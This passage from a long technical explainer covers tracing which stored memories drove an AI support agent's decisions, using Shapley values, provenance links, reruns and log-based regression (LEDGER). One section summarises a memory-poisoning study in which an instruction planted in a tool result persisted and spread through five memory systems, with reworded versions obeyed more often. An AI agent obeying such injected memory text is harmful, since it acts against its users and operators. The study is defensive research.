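The largest gap is in the redundant cases, where the researchers selected pairs for the property that defeats leave-one-out tests. The result confirms that real models can behave as the theorem describes, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use. For joint faults, the overall totals imply that leave-one-out had a recovery rate of 78 out of 85, the same as MeClear. The paper emphasizes that leave-one-out never selected exactly the two planted memories, but deleting either member of a joint pair is enough to correct the answer.

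ContextCite and ProxySPEX, with 32 random removals each, came much closer. The table gives results for all 745 cases, again in percent.

| Method | Selected every planted memory | Selected exactly those | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 64.2 | 34.2 | 56.8 |
| ContextCite | 81.2 | 43.5 | 81.5 |
| ProxySPEX | 76.8 | 54.2 | 77.3 |
| MeClear | 86.7 | 47.0 | 82.3 |

The paper gives MeClear's overall recovery as 82.3% in one place and 80.5% in another, while the rates for the three kinds of fault work out to 609 of 745 cases, or 81.7%. Depending on which figure is right, MeClear is slightly ahead of ContextCite or slightly behind, and the paper's confidence intervals for the difference include zero. Recall also averages 83.8% across the three groups, but the reported total is 85.9%. MeClear's advantage over leave-one-out is far too large for these discrepancies to matter, but there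 is no good evidence that Shapley values beat ContextCite's linear fit on this task.

The individual values are also noisy. One question asked in which month a man named John was in Italy. The correct answer was December 2023, but two planted paraphrases gave January. Adding either paraphrase, or both, lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.50. MeClear found and removed both, while ContextCite selected neither and ProxySPEX only one. But MeClear assigned the two paraphrases different values, −0.094 and −0.219, even though they had the same meaning and effect, most likely because of sampling error. Yang and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on this error, but for five memories and 16 orders it guarantees only that the estimates are within about 0.81 of the exact values, with 95% confidence. With so few orders, we couldn't distinguish A's 0.34 from B's 0.36.

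MeClear also measures whether an answer is correct, not which action the agent chose, so a planted memory that changes one wrong answer into another has a value of zero even though it determined what the agent said. In 36.5% of all cases, MeClear restored the right answer after deleting some harmless memories too, so recovery doesn't prove that the deleted memories caused the error. To explain the refund, a developer would keep the averaging over orders but replace the correctness score with the probability of a refund.

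### Erasing a lesson from every record

An agent may describe a useful discovery in several episodes and again in its general notes. Deleting every record of the discovery tests whether the agent depends on it, even if we don't know how much each record contributes. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) used this test on agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent spent 30 hours on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and had no assigned task. The software reset its context every hour, so the agent had to save what it learned in files, mainly a log of episodes and a file of general knowledge.

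The researchers later gave the agents one-hour goals, such as building as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. One agent had recorded this technique. The researchers erased every mention of it from both files and ran the edited and original versions five times each. The average fell from six towers to two.

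The agent's scores on three other goals did not change. This makes it unlikely that the edit had simply damaged the files, and it does part of the job of a placebo. Two other agents received similar edits:

- One had discovered that a block flies higher if the agent throws it in the middle of a jump. Without this knowledge, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the island's highest point. It did better at a different goal, getting as many objects as possible up there, perhaps because it went back to placing them by hand.
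- The other had wrongly concluded that it should build towers by throwing blocks, not placing them. It built taller towers once the researchers erased this belief.

These effects are large, and the link between the erased text and the lost skill is unusually specific. However, the researchers chose the three agents, and the five runs repeat a test on one set of files, so the results don't show how often such edits work. The edits also covered only the two memory files, so traces of a technique may have remained in any programs or other notes the agents saved.

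An agent can also relearn what a missing memory contained. In another run, an agent with empty memory files threw the rock, noticed the new blocks and had five towers standing by the end. The drop from six towers to two therefore measures what the memory added beyond what the agent could rediscover in an hour. The difference might shrink in a longer test.

### Objections to dividing the credit

The figure of 0.34 is the average of A's effect on the probability of the refund when B is present, 0.02, and when B is absent, 0.66. No single deletion changes the probability by 0.34, and the agent never faced a situation without B. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) adopts the Shapley value but notes that such methods have to replay the system on combinations of memories that never occurred. Ordinary logs may not contain enough combinations to replace those replays.

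The problem grows with the number of memories. With n memories, the comparison with the real context gets only 1/n of the weight. For twenty memories, 95% of the weight therefore goes to contexts that lack at least one other memory, and some of these may make little sense. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which deleting a sentence about Charlie makes "he" in the next sentence refer to John. Separate memories depend on each other's wording less often, but a reflection that begins "as in the previous case" could have the same problem.

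The division of credit is also partly a convention. *MemTrial* (2026) describes the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value as the two classic ways to divide a joint payoff. The Banzhaf value averages a memory's effect over every set of the other memories, while the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the memories could be added. The two rules agree for a pair such as A and B. But if any one of three memories is enough to produce an action, the Shapley value gives each a third of the effect, while the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter and leaves a quarter unassigned.

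The result also depends on how the software divides text into records. If it stored a duplicate of reflection B, three nearly interchangeable records would share the 0.70. A's value would fall from 0.34 to about 0.23, even though neither A nor the model had changed.

The objection about unreal contexts is weaker than it seems, because every claim about influence compares what happened with something that didn't. Even a leave-one-out test uses a context that the agent never received. The developer needs to test the context that lacks both A and B to learn that the refund depended on them. The averaging is harder to defend as a description of one past decision, because it combines answers to several different questions into one number.

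The Shapley rule is a convention with a principled basis. *MemLens* (2026), which uses it to value stored memories, lists three of its properties: a memory that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable memories get equal shares, and values for separate measures of success can be added together. The shares also add up to the total effect, and Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. These are good reasons to use the rule when a developer has to rank records for inspection or deletion, but they only justify how it divides credit and are not evidence of how the model arrived at the refund.

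When only two or three memories are suspect, it is better to report the probabilities themselves. The table at the start of this section shows that either record was enough to make a refund likely, and that a refund would have been rare with neither. In larger contexts, the developer can use a Shapley estimate or a fitted formula to pick out candidates, and should then delete them together in a separate test. An investigator who has to divide the shop's losses between the people responsible for A and for B still needs a legal or contractual rule, because the values 0.34 and 0.36 don't provide one.

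## How can influence be followed through summaries, plans and later memories?

The Shapley calculation gave 0.34 to episode A and 0.36 to reflection B as separate items in the same context. But a model wrote B partly from A, so some of B's influence on the refund may come from A. Influence can also pass through the agent's own plan, which stays in the context for later steps, and through the refund itself, which the software stores as a new episode. To trace this indirect influence, a developer needs a record of which texts produced which, and reruns that start before the intermediate texts were written.

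### The record behind a memory

Software can attach provenance to a memory at the moment it writes it. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of recorded agent runs, recommend storing the type of source, the time, the author, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced the text, a confidence level and the history of updates. An invented record for reflection B could look like this:

```
id            B, version 1
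text          "refund delayed customers at once"
kind          reflection (inferred by a model)
parents       episode A, version 1
              episode G, version 1
operation     compare two episodes, write one lesson
author        reflection-model, version 2026-08-01
approved by   employee 17
written       2026-09-03, 02:14
valid         from 2026-09-03, no end date
confidence    0.8
```

Each parent link means the model used the episode as material for B. It doesn't show that the lesson follows from the episode or that the episode made a difference. The model might have written the same lesson from episode G alone.

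If a clean-up job later shortens B, the new text needs its own identifier. Otherwise employee 17's approval would seem to cover words she never read. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) adopts this rule in its analysis of agents that learn from their own past runs. In that analysis, every rewrite or merge creates a new object with its own labels and list of parents.

### How Zep keeps the links

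Zep (2026), a company that sells agent memory, describes its design in *How Zep tracks provenance in agent memory*. The software keeps every chat message, document section and data record as it arrived. A model reads these sources and extracts entities, such as a patient and a drug, and facts that connect them, such as "Patient has a penicillin allergy". The software lists the sources that contributed to each fact. It needs a list rather than a single pointer because a fact may combine several sources and may not match the wording of any of them.

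The software updates the lists as the store changes:

- When it merges two entities, such as "J. Smith" and "John Smith", the merged entity keeps the sources of both.
- When a new source repeats a fact, the source joins that fact's list.
- When a new source contradicts a fact, it joins the list too. The software marks the fact as no longer valid, with a date, but keeps it.

The length of a list is therefore not a measure of support, since a contradiction also adds an entry.

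When someone deletes a source, the software removes a fact only if no remaining source supports it. In Zep's example, a patient's intake chat, health record and lab report all mention an allergy. Deleting the chat leaves the allergy fact in place but removes "Patient prefers contact by chat", which had no other source.

This rule works well for facts that each source can establish by itself, but less well for lessons. If a store treated reflection B this way, deleting episode A would leave B unchanged because episode G still supports it. But a lesson drawn from one case is weaker than a lesson drawn from two, and B's wording may come entirely from A. Zep acknowledges that, after a deletion, its software doesn't rewrite summaries that other sources still support, so those summaries can keep traces of the deleted source.

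The links also let an application filter memories by origin. Zep points out that the right filter depends on the use. An allergy warning should appear if any of its sources is verified, while a record of consent should count only if all of its sources are verified. The shop could apply the stricter filter to lessons, letting its agent retrieve a reflection only if every parent episode complied with the refund policy.

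### What summaries lose

Links survive only if every program that rewrites the store passes them on. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an account of deploying a memory system, describes a merging step that failed to do this. When it combined similar lessons, it rebuilt each lesson's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of cases supporting the lesson and a tag that another team relied on. The developers now require merging to preserve this information and enforce the rule with an automatic test. The merging step reports the total support before and after, and if the model leaves a lesson out of its merged text, the software carries that lesson over word for word.

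Even an intact list of parents may be incomplete, because a model that cites its sources can leave some out. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes that reviewers judge each memory twice, once against the passages its writer cited and once against a wider part of the earlier history. If only the wider history supports the memory, the memory is sound but its list of parents is incomplete. If neither supports it, the problem is the memory itself. For the refund, this check would distinguish a reflection with a missing link from one that the model made up.

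Summaries also tend to lose information about how much authority their sources had. In the tests in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), summaries by models from three families removed or weakened this information. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, point out that ordinary quality tests can miss such losses, since a summary may score well on recall and still lack the attributions that a later audit needs. They also cite an evaluation by Kwon (2026), in which an agent was worse off with a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source than with an empty memory, because it could no longer correct the conclusion. Saving the source first solved the problem.

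Comparing texts afterwards can't reliably restore a lost link between a piece of evidence and an action. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a model may paraphrase, condense and combine the evidence several times before it affects an action, so the final text may share no phrase with the original.

### One source that looks like several

Suppose the software stores the refund for the late parcel as a new episode, H, with a high rating from the customer. A model that looks for patterns now finds three episodes in which a quick refund went well, A, G and H. It might raise the confidence assigned to B, or write a second reflection with the same message. But the agent issued the refund in H because it had A and B in its context. H is evidence that this customer liked getting her money back, but not independent evidence that refunding is the right response, because the agent was already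 following that rule.

Ding and colleagues call this kind of false confirmation "corroboration laundering" and list it among the typical failures of provenance. *Memory Is a Derivation* guards against it by not accepting earlier memories as independent evidence for a claim from the same history. A store with complete links could apply the same principle by tracing each supporting record to its original sources and counting each source once. For H, the store would also need a record of which memories were in the agent's context, because H records new events and does not summarize A.

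Simple counting errors have the same effect. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, the model listed the numbers of the lessons it had merged. If it repeated a number, an early version of the software counted that lesson's support twice. An automated code reviewer found the mistake before any person did.

### Permanent records and deletion requests

Suppose the customer in episode A asks the shop to erase her data. Deleting A from the memory store is not enough. Ding and colleagues describe how one fact can also remain in raw logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, memories shared with other agents and stored procedures. In the refund example, the complete context that the shop saved for reruns also contains A's full text.

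Parent links help here because the software can follow them to everything that came from A. Without them, current systems do badly. Ding and colleagues report that systems scored 3% on one type of task and 1% on another in MEME, a benchmark that tests whether a change to one memory reaches the memories that depend on it. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 dealt with retrieving memories, 66 with forgetting them and 27 with undoing the consequences of a bad memory.

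The records that make deletion possible are themselves meant to be permanent. Ding and colleagues argue that a system can't fulfill a deletion request in an append-only log without violating the append-only rule. In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial solution: a system could sign the structure of the record, meaning its items, links and order, instead of the full text. That may be enough to reveal later removals or reordering without disclosing the memories' contents.

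The shop could then erase A's text but keep its identifier and links. An auditor would still see that A was in the context and that B came from it, but nobody could measure A's influence by rerunning the decision with A in place. If a dispute seems likely, the shop has to run those tests before it erases the text.

### Ancestors that explain little

Episode H raises the question of what should count as a parent. The agent had A, B and C in its context when it issued the refund, so all three might have shaped what happened. The safe choice is to record them all. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou do this for stored lessons. With m for an episode, H for the set of episodes that a model summarizes (not to be confused with episode H) and s for the new lesson, their rule is:

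P(m) = the stored lessons in the context during m

P(s) = P(H) = the union of P(m) over all episodes m in H

A new lesson's record therefore lists the identifiers of every lesson that was in the context during any of the episodes it was drawn from, whether or not the agent used that lesson. The identifiers stay on the record even after someone deletes the lessons they refer to.

Under this rule, a lesson soon has too many ancestors for the list to be informative. Suppose each episode has 5 lessons in its context, drawn at random from the 200 lessons written in the previous month, and each new lesson summarizes 5 episodes. A new lesson then has about 24 different parents. If each parent also has 24 parents among the 200 lessons from the month before, about 95% of those 200 are grandparents of the new lesson. Real retrieval favors similar cases, so ancestry would spread more slowly across the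 whole store. But within one subject, such as late parcels, nearly every old lesson would soon be an ancestor of every new one.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou used the rule to test whether bad lessons produce more bad lessons. They flagged a lesson if the success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower for agents that retrieved it than for agents that did not. They then compared lessons with at least one flagged parent to lessons with none. In most of six settings, flagged lessons were more common among those with a flagged parent. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on the simulated household chores of ALFWorld.

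The researchers describe this only as an association. Agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the parent lesson and its child look bad. The group without flagged parents also includes lessons whose parents nobody could classify. The available data lacked group sizes and any usable measure of uncertainty, and the researchers had not checked the totals against the detailed logs.

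The flags are also noisy, because a lesson needed only three retrievals to qualify. If agents normally succeed on half their tasks, a harmless lesson with three retrievals has a 50% chance of at most one success, which would get it flagged. A lesson with many parents is more likely to have a flagged parent by chance. The audit is a reasonable way to find lessons worth testing, but it gives almost no information about whether one lesson caused another.

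A separate experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that storing lessons affects performance. Agents wrote guidance for each task from past episodes, then either discarded it or kept it for later tasks. Discarding it raised the success rate in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. However, when agents store no lessons, every episode has an empty parent set, so the lineage record omits the temporary guidance that shaped the agent's actions.

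### Direct and total effects

A longer version of the refund shows why the starting point of a rerun matters. At step 1, the agent reads A, B and note C and writes a plan. At steps 2 and 3, it looks up the order and the tracking page. At step 4, it acts, with the plan and the memories still in its context. If A and B are there at step 1, the agent plans to "apologize and refund" in 80% of runs. Without them, it does so in 10%. Otherwise, it plans to send a tracking link. The invented probabilities of a refund at step 4 are:

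| Plan from step 1 | With A and B at step 4 | Without A and B at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Apologize and refund" | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| "Send a tracking link" | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The logged run contains the refund plan. If the developer deletes A and B at step 4 and reruns only that step, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.91. These 4 points are the **direct effect** of the two memories, meaning their effect on the action with everything in between held fixed:

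direct effect = π(refund | recorded plan, with A and B) − π(refund | recorded plan, without them)

If she deletes them before step 1 and lets the agent write a new plan, she gets the **total effect**, which includes every route through the later steps:

- with A and B: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80
- without them: 0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.10

The total effect is 70 points. A test at step 4 would miss nearly all of it, because the plan already contains the decision to refund.

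The rest of the total is an indirect effect through the plan. Subtracting 4 from 70 doesn't give its size, because the 4 points apply to one recorded plan and the 70 points are an average over the plans the agent might write. The direct effect is 7 points and the indirect effect 63 when averaged over the plans the agent writes with A and B in its context. They are 17.5 and 52.5 points when averaged over the plans it writes without them. Both divisions are valid, and they differ because the plan and the memories can partly replace each other, just as A and B can.

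To include a route, a rerun has to start before that route begins. For episode A, the choices are:

| Route from A to the refund | Where the rerun starts | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| A's own text at the last step | Step 4 | The action |
| The agent's plan | Step 1 | The plan, the lookups and the action |
| Reflection B | The moment the model wrote B | B's text, then the whole refund task |
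| Other episodes in between | The moment the software stored A | Every later task and memory |

The same reasoning applies to repairs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou state formally that deleting only a parent leaves its existing descendants and all past episodes unchanged. Even after both A and B are deleted, a model can write a new reflection from G and H that repeats the old rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, to distinguish it from retrieving the faulty lesson again.

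### How planted text spread through five memory systems

Ordinary lessons are hard to trace because the same idea can arise more than once. A researcher who plants a distinctive text can recognize it later, even after a model has rewritten it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study attacks on agent memory, and its measurements also show how text moves through a memory store in general.

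They gave agents series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a fresh session. In the first session, they added an unwanted instruction to one tool result. After each session, the memory system processed a record of it. This record left out the memories the agent had retrieved, so old text could not be copied into new entries automatically. It could reappear only if the agent repeated it or acted on it, or if the memory system rewrote an existing entry. A language model judged which entries and retrieved texts contained all or part of the instruction.

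Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways for the instruction to reach a later session. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry from the first session. In propagation, it retrieves an entry that received the content later. The table gives results in percent for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 series of tasks, with each series in one area. Graphiti is the open-source part of Zep's system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later sessions that retrieved it | Retrievals that included a later copy | Later sessions with the unwanted behavior |
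|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 39.7 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 22.7 | 15.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 21.9 | 7.9 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 37.7 | 20.4 |

In every system, some retrievals included later copies, so deleting the original entries partway through would not have removed the content. But later copies appeared without an original in at most 8% of retrievals, and most of the exposure came from the original entries staying in the store.

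The table also shows that agents often saw the instruction without following it. When it was in the context, agents followed it in about a quarter of sessions with four of the systems and in 14% with Mem0. A model then reworded the instruction for each system. With Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72% of later sessions, but the unwanted behavior rose from 15% to 46%. A lineage record would look much the same before and after the rewording.

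The rewording also raised the share of retrievals with later copies, by an average of 22 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies may reinforce each other by making an instruction look like an established requirement. This is plausible, and resembles the way H seems to confirm B. But the figures can't establish it, because following the instruction also produces new copies when the agent records having done so.

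The rates depend on how full the memory store is. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations and then mixed tasks from different areas, agents showed the unwanted behavior in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and agents using Letta never showed it.

Provenance links can themselves carry influence. In one Memora run, the search returned 12 harmless facts, and the software then added the 7 earlier episodes linked to them. One of those episodes contained the planted instruction. A log of the search results alone would not have shown how the instruction reached the agent.

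The method has limits for tracing the refund. It recognizes copies by their content and doesn't record where each came from, which works only because nobody else would write the planted text. If a model wrote "refund delayed customers at once" in October, a judge could match it to reflection B but couldn't tell whether it came from B or from new cases. The simulated applications also kept their state between sessions, so a message that an agent sent in the first session could influence a later one without passing through memory.

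### Rerunning a whole history

In principle, a long enough rerun captures a memory's influence through every route. Suppose the software stored episode A after task 3,000, and the refund was task 4,471. To measure A's total effect, the developer would restore two copies of the memory store as it was after task 3,000, delete A from one, and let the agent work through the next 1,471 tasks with each. Since a single run proves little, she might do this 20 times with A and 20 times without, which would take 58,840 tasks to explain one refund.

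Testing the recorded links one by one takes less computation but can still require many replays. Wang and colleagues estimate one replay for each link that might represent a real dependence. With 24 parents per lesson, two generations contain 600 links, and repeating each test to average out chance would take more replays.

Long reruns also diverge for reasons unrelated to A. If the agent words one reply differently, the software stores a different episode, and a later search may rank the records differently. The agent then retrieves something else and writes another different episode. After a few hundred tasks, two reruns that both include A may have quite different stores. Only a difference larger than this can be attributed to A's absence.

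Simulating the outside world also becomes harder, since a customer who gets a different answer may never write again. With live systems, the agent could pay someone twice. This risk is hard to remove because, as Ding and colleagues explain, a restarted agent tends to send slightly different requests, which the systems treat as new.

It is more practical to test short sections of the route and combine the results. To test the link from A to B, the developer reruns only the model that writes reflections. Suppose this model produces a rule to refund at once in 90% of runs from A and G together, and in 60% from G alone. In the earlier tests, with note C in place and A absent, adding B raised the probability of a refund from 0.10 to 0.78. Episode A then raised the probability through B by about 0.30 × 0.68, or 20 percentage points.

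This takes a few hundred model calls instead of tens of thousands of tasks. But the multiplication assumes that B's wording matters only through whether it contains the rule, and that nothing else in the refund context depends on whether the model wrote B. If agents had already followed B in other cases and the context included some of those episodes, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the product. The developer could check the retrieval logs for the tasks in between to see whether such episodes exist, then rerun those tasks too.

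## Can ordinary logs show which memories matter, without reruns?

Explaining one decision by rerunning it can take thousands of model calls, and it's impossible once the model has been retired. The shop's support agent already produces evidence without any reruns. For each task, the retrieval log lists the memories in the context, and the shop usually records whether the task succeeded. After 100,000 tasks, a developer might hope to learn how much each memory helps or hurts by comparing the tasks that had it with the tasks that didn't.

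Two things make it hard to tell from ordinary logs which memories matter. The software picks memories to suit the task, so the tasks that had policy note C differed from the rest to begin with. And if it always retrieves two memories together, the log contains no task that had one without the other.

### Good memories on hard tasks

Suppose the agent handles 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, and note C helps with both. C is about disputed refunds, so the software retrieves it for most of the hard tasks and few of the easy ones.

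| | Tasks with C | Success with C | Tasks without C | Success without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 92% | 450 | 90% |
| Hard | 400 | 50% | 100 | 40% |
| All | 450 | 55% | 550 | 81% |

Note C raises the agent's success rate by 2 percentage points on easy tasks and by 10 on hard ones. Yet across all tasks, the agent succeeds 26 points less often when it has C, because it retrieves C more often on hard tasks, which it is more likely to fail. Statisticians call this confounding. A program that deleted the memories with the lowest success rates would delete C even though it helps.

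*When to Forget* (2026) proposes such a score, the success rate on tasks for which the software retrieved the memory. It describes the score as a measure of association, not cause. Memories retrieved on hard tasks score lower because the tasks are hard, and memories retrieved alongside useful ones score higher even if they contributed nothing. The paper claims only that favoring high-scoring memories tends to improve retrieval, whatever the reason for their scores. That may be true on average, but it would be false for note C.

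*RoMeRL* (2026) splits a memory's average logged result into three parts:

average result = result on the same tasks without the memory + the memory's own effect + attribution bias

For note C, the first part is 46%, the success rate its 450 tasks would have had without it. The note's own effect is 9 points, and the bias is zero. The naive comparison is wrong because it replaces that 46% with the 81% from other, easier tasks. Attribution bias can arise when a useless memory usually appears next to a good one. If the bias is large enough, a memory with no effect or a harmful one looks helpful, which *RoMeRL* calls the memory-reward trap. Software that favors high-scoring memories will then retrieve that memory more often. The extra retrievals make its average more precise but don't bring it any closer to the memory's own effect.

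A developer who records difficulty can compare cases of equal difficulty, as in the first two rows of the table. This works only if she records everything that affects both retrieval and success. She can log the product and the number of days the parcel is late, but probably not how clearly the customer described the problem, which affects both what the search finds and how well the agent replies.

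### Four memories and six tasks

Even if every task were equally hard, a log might not contain enough information to fix a memory's value. Arman Behnam examines this problem in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*. In the simplest version of the model, each memory adds a fixed amount to the chance of success:

expected success = baseline + sum of the values of the retrieved memories

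The baseline is the expected success with no memories in the context. When effects add up like this, a memory's Shapley value is the amount it adds.

In Behnam's example, the software retrieves each of the six possible pairs of four memories once. These six results are not enough to determine the five unknowns (four values and the baseline). With invented numbers for the shop's records A to D, all three sets of values below fit the same log.

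| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Episode A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reflection B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Note C | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Episode D | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Predicted success with A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Predicted success with C and D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Adding some amount s to every memory's value and subtracting 2s from the baseline turns one set into another. Each task has exactly two memories, so its prediction changes by 2s − 2s = 0. Episode D does harm in set 1, helps in set 2 and has no effect in set 3. When several solutions fit equally well, standard fitting methods return the one with small numbers, so they would return set 3 without warning that the other sets fit the data just as well.

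Logging more tasks of the same kind doesn't help, because the same cancellation applies to every task. Behnam proves that if the software retrieves exactly k memories for every task, no log, however long, can determine any memory's value, because adding s to every value and subtracting ks from the baseline changes no prediction. The proof also covers models in which pairs or larger groups of memories have joint effects.

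The log in the example does determine the differences between the memories' values, since B is worth 0.10 more than A in all three sets. If the agent will always retrieve two memories, the developer can choose the best two from these differences alone. But she can't tell whether the agent would do better with no memories, or whether D does harm or just helps less than the others.

### What would make the values determined

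One more task with a different number of memories would distinguish the three sets in the example. With A alone in the context, set 1 predicts 0.60, set 2 predicts 0.45 and set 3 predicts 0.50. In the additive model, a log needs at least two retrieval sizes to determine the memories' effects, and more if it has to separate joint effects. Even then, the estimates can be very imprecise. If only one task had a different size, the choice among the three sets would depend on a single success or failure.

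Varying the size isn't enough if each question has its own private memories. If a question has ten private memories and the agent answers it once, that one result can determine at most one of the ten unknown values. Questions have to share a store, so that the same memory is recalled alongside different memories.

The retrieved sets also must not be nested. Sets are nested when each smaller one lies inside the larger ones. Suppose the software retrieves the best 3, 5 or 8 matches for a question, always from the same ranking. Every retrieval then includes that question's top three. If no question's top three are ever retrieved for another question, raising the value of every top-three memory by s and lowering the baseline by 3s leaves every prediction unchanged, just as with a fixed size.

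Finally, if the software always retrieves A and B together, the log can at best determine the total of their values, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would fit the log equally well. This is likely here because both memories are about late parcels and so rank highly for the same queries.

All these conditions depend only on which memories the software retrieved, not on how the tasks turned out, so a developer can check them before estimating anything. For the additive model, she needs the number of tasks and how often the software retrieved each memory and each pair of memories together.

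Behnam ran this check on 14 memory benchmarks, using each benchmark's own kind of store and several retrieval sizes, for 55 configurations in all. None determined the value of any individual memory. Twelve of the benchmarks give each question, document or conversation its own memories. The other two, MultiHopRAG and HELMET, each have a shared store but use a fixed retrieval size.

The audit mainly confirms that benchmarks meet the conditions of the theorem, which then guarantees the zeros. This is a serious problem for anyone who scores memories from benchmark logs, although the benchmarks' designers wanted to compare the accuracy of answers, not to value memories. A deployed agent's log could be better, for instance if its software retrieves only memories above a similarity threshold and so produces sets of different sizes. But then the number of memories depends on the question, and the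 tasks with few memories may also be the unusual, difficult ones. This confounding could make the values wrong even if the log determines them.

### How LEDGER works

Behnam's method, LEDGER, takes three steps. The first is to estimate only what the log determines. LEDGER writes the log as a matrix X, with one row per task, one column per memory and an extra column of ones for the baseline. An entry is 1 if the memory was in the context for that task. A set of changes h to the values is invisible if Xh = 0, since no prediction changes. If some invisible change would alter a memory's value, LEDGER reports the value as undetermined. It estimates the rest from the results r by ridge regression, a version of least squares that slightly favors small values:

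estimated values = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀr, with λ = 0.01

Each estimate comes with a confidence interval.

The second step merges memories that the software retrieved on exactly the same tasks and estimates their total value. In one test, the log determined values for 81.5% of 992 memories before merging and 99.2% of the 869 units that remained afterward. This increase overstates the improvement, because none of the about 184 memories that lacked a determined value received one of its own. They ended up in about 61 units, nearly all of which received only a total. The rule also ignores content, so it merges unrelated memories with the same retrieval history and keeps near-duplicates apart if the software retrieved them on different tasks.

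The third step changes future retrieval so that the next log determines more:

1. Draw the number of memories at random from 3, 5 and 8.
2. Find the 20 memories most similar to the query.
3. Fill about 40% of the places with those of the 20 that the software has retrieved least often so far.
4. Fill the remaining places with the most similar memories.

Because the retrieval counts keep changing, the same question receives different memories each time, which breaks the nesting.

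Behnam tested LEDGER's rule on HotpotQA, putting the passages for 300 questions into one store of 2,971 memories. The software retrieved memories 24 times for each question. The rule determined the values of about 2,370 memories (79.7%), while ordinary similarity ranking with the same three sizes determined the values of about 3 (0.1%).

The table shows the effect on accuracy relative to ordinary ranking. LongMemEval and LoCoMo test whether an assistant can answer questions about long chat histories.

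| Dataset | Questions | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1,600 | −2.6 | −4.2 to −0.9 |
| LongMemEval | 479 | +0.8 | −1.9 to +3.8 |
| LoCoMo | 1,542 | +2.7 | +1.0 to +4.4 |

On HotpotQA, the loss came from questions for which ordinary ranking had already found all the evidence. On those questions, the less-used memories sometimes displaced a passage the agent needed, and accuracy fell by 6.9 points. Accuracy on the other questions rose by 0.7 points, which could be chance. On LoCoMo, ordinary ranking found only 24% of the evidence, so LEDGER had less to displace.

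Drawing memories from the whole store at random lowered accuracy much more. One such rule, which replaced the usual memories with random ones in 30% of cases, determined 98.9% of the values but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 13.3 points. Another, which added heavy noise to the similarity scores, determined every value but lowered accuracy by 37 points.

The figure of 0.797 is close to a best case. On two LoCoMo conversations, LEDGER's rule determined only 0.321 of the values, compared with 0.193 for ordinary ranking. A preregistered test on three of the audited benchmarks also missed its targets, with fractions of 0.46, 0.13 and 0.08. Few deployed agents receive the same question 24 times. A shared store can also reduce accuracy. When Behnam pooled the chat histories in LongMemEval, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 26.0% because the search had to find the evidence among other people's conversations.

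### Are the determined values right?

Even a uniquely determined value may be wrong, because the model behind it may be wrong. LEDGER's estimates on real logs assume that the effects of different memories can be added together. Episode A and reflection B violate this assumption, since either alone is enough to produce the refund. Modeling joint effects between pairs of memories would require estimating about 4.4 million unknowns for 2,971 memories from only 7,200 tasks.

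Confounding is a more basic problem. In an appendix on assumptions, Behnam divides the result of a task into three parts:

result = average success with these memories + how this question differs from the average + chance

The regression can separate the memories' effect from the second part only if that part has no systematic link to which memories are in the context. This would hold if the software chose memories independently of the question, but retrieval by similarity depends on the question, and LEDGER's rule still picks from the 20 closest matches. Behnam therefore describes the estimates on such logs as associations. For note C, LEDGER could report a determined value of about −26 points with a narrow interval, even though C helps on every kind of task.

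Adding features of the question to the regression removes the part of the bias that those features capture. In the HotpotQA test, where the same questions recur, a developer could add one term per question, so that the regression compares only attempts at the same question. However, adding terms never increases the number of memories whose values the regression can determine, and it can reduce that number.

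The tests of LEDGER's intervals don't address confounding. Nobody knows the true values in a real log, so Behnam tested the intervals on synthetic logs generated from the model itself, with randomly chosen sets of memories. In the additive case, all the reported intervals contained the true values in at least 97.7% of these logs, against a target of 95%. This is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but the tests don't measure how far a real agent's log departs from those assumptions.

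When pairs had joint effects, the preregistered test failed, with a worst result of 57.2%. The test had included values that LEDGER would report as undetermined. Behnam then excluded those values, which raised the worst result to 99.4%, and labels this analysis as chosen after the failure. Excluding them is reasonable because LEDGER gives no interval for undetermined values.

The intervals are also valid only if retrieval does not depend on past results. An agent that ranks its memories by their success so far violates this condition. Intervals that allow for such feedback were several times wider in the synthetic tests.

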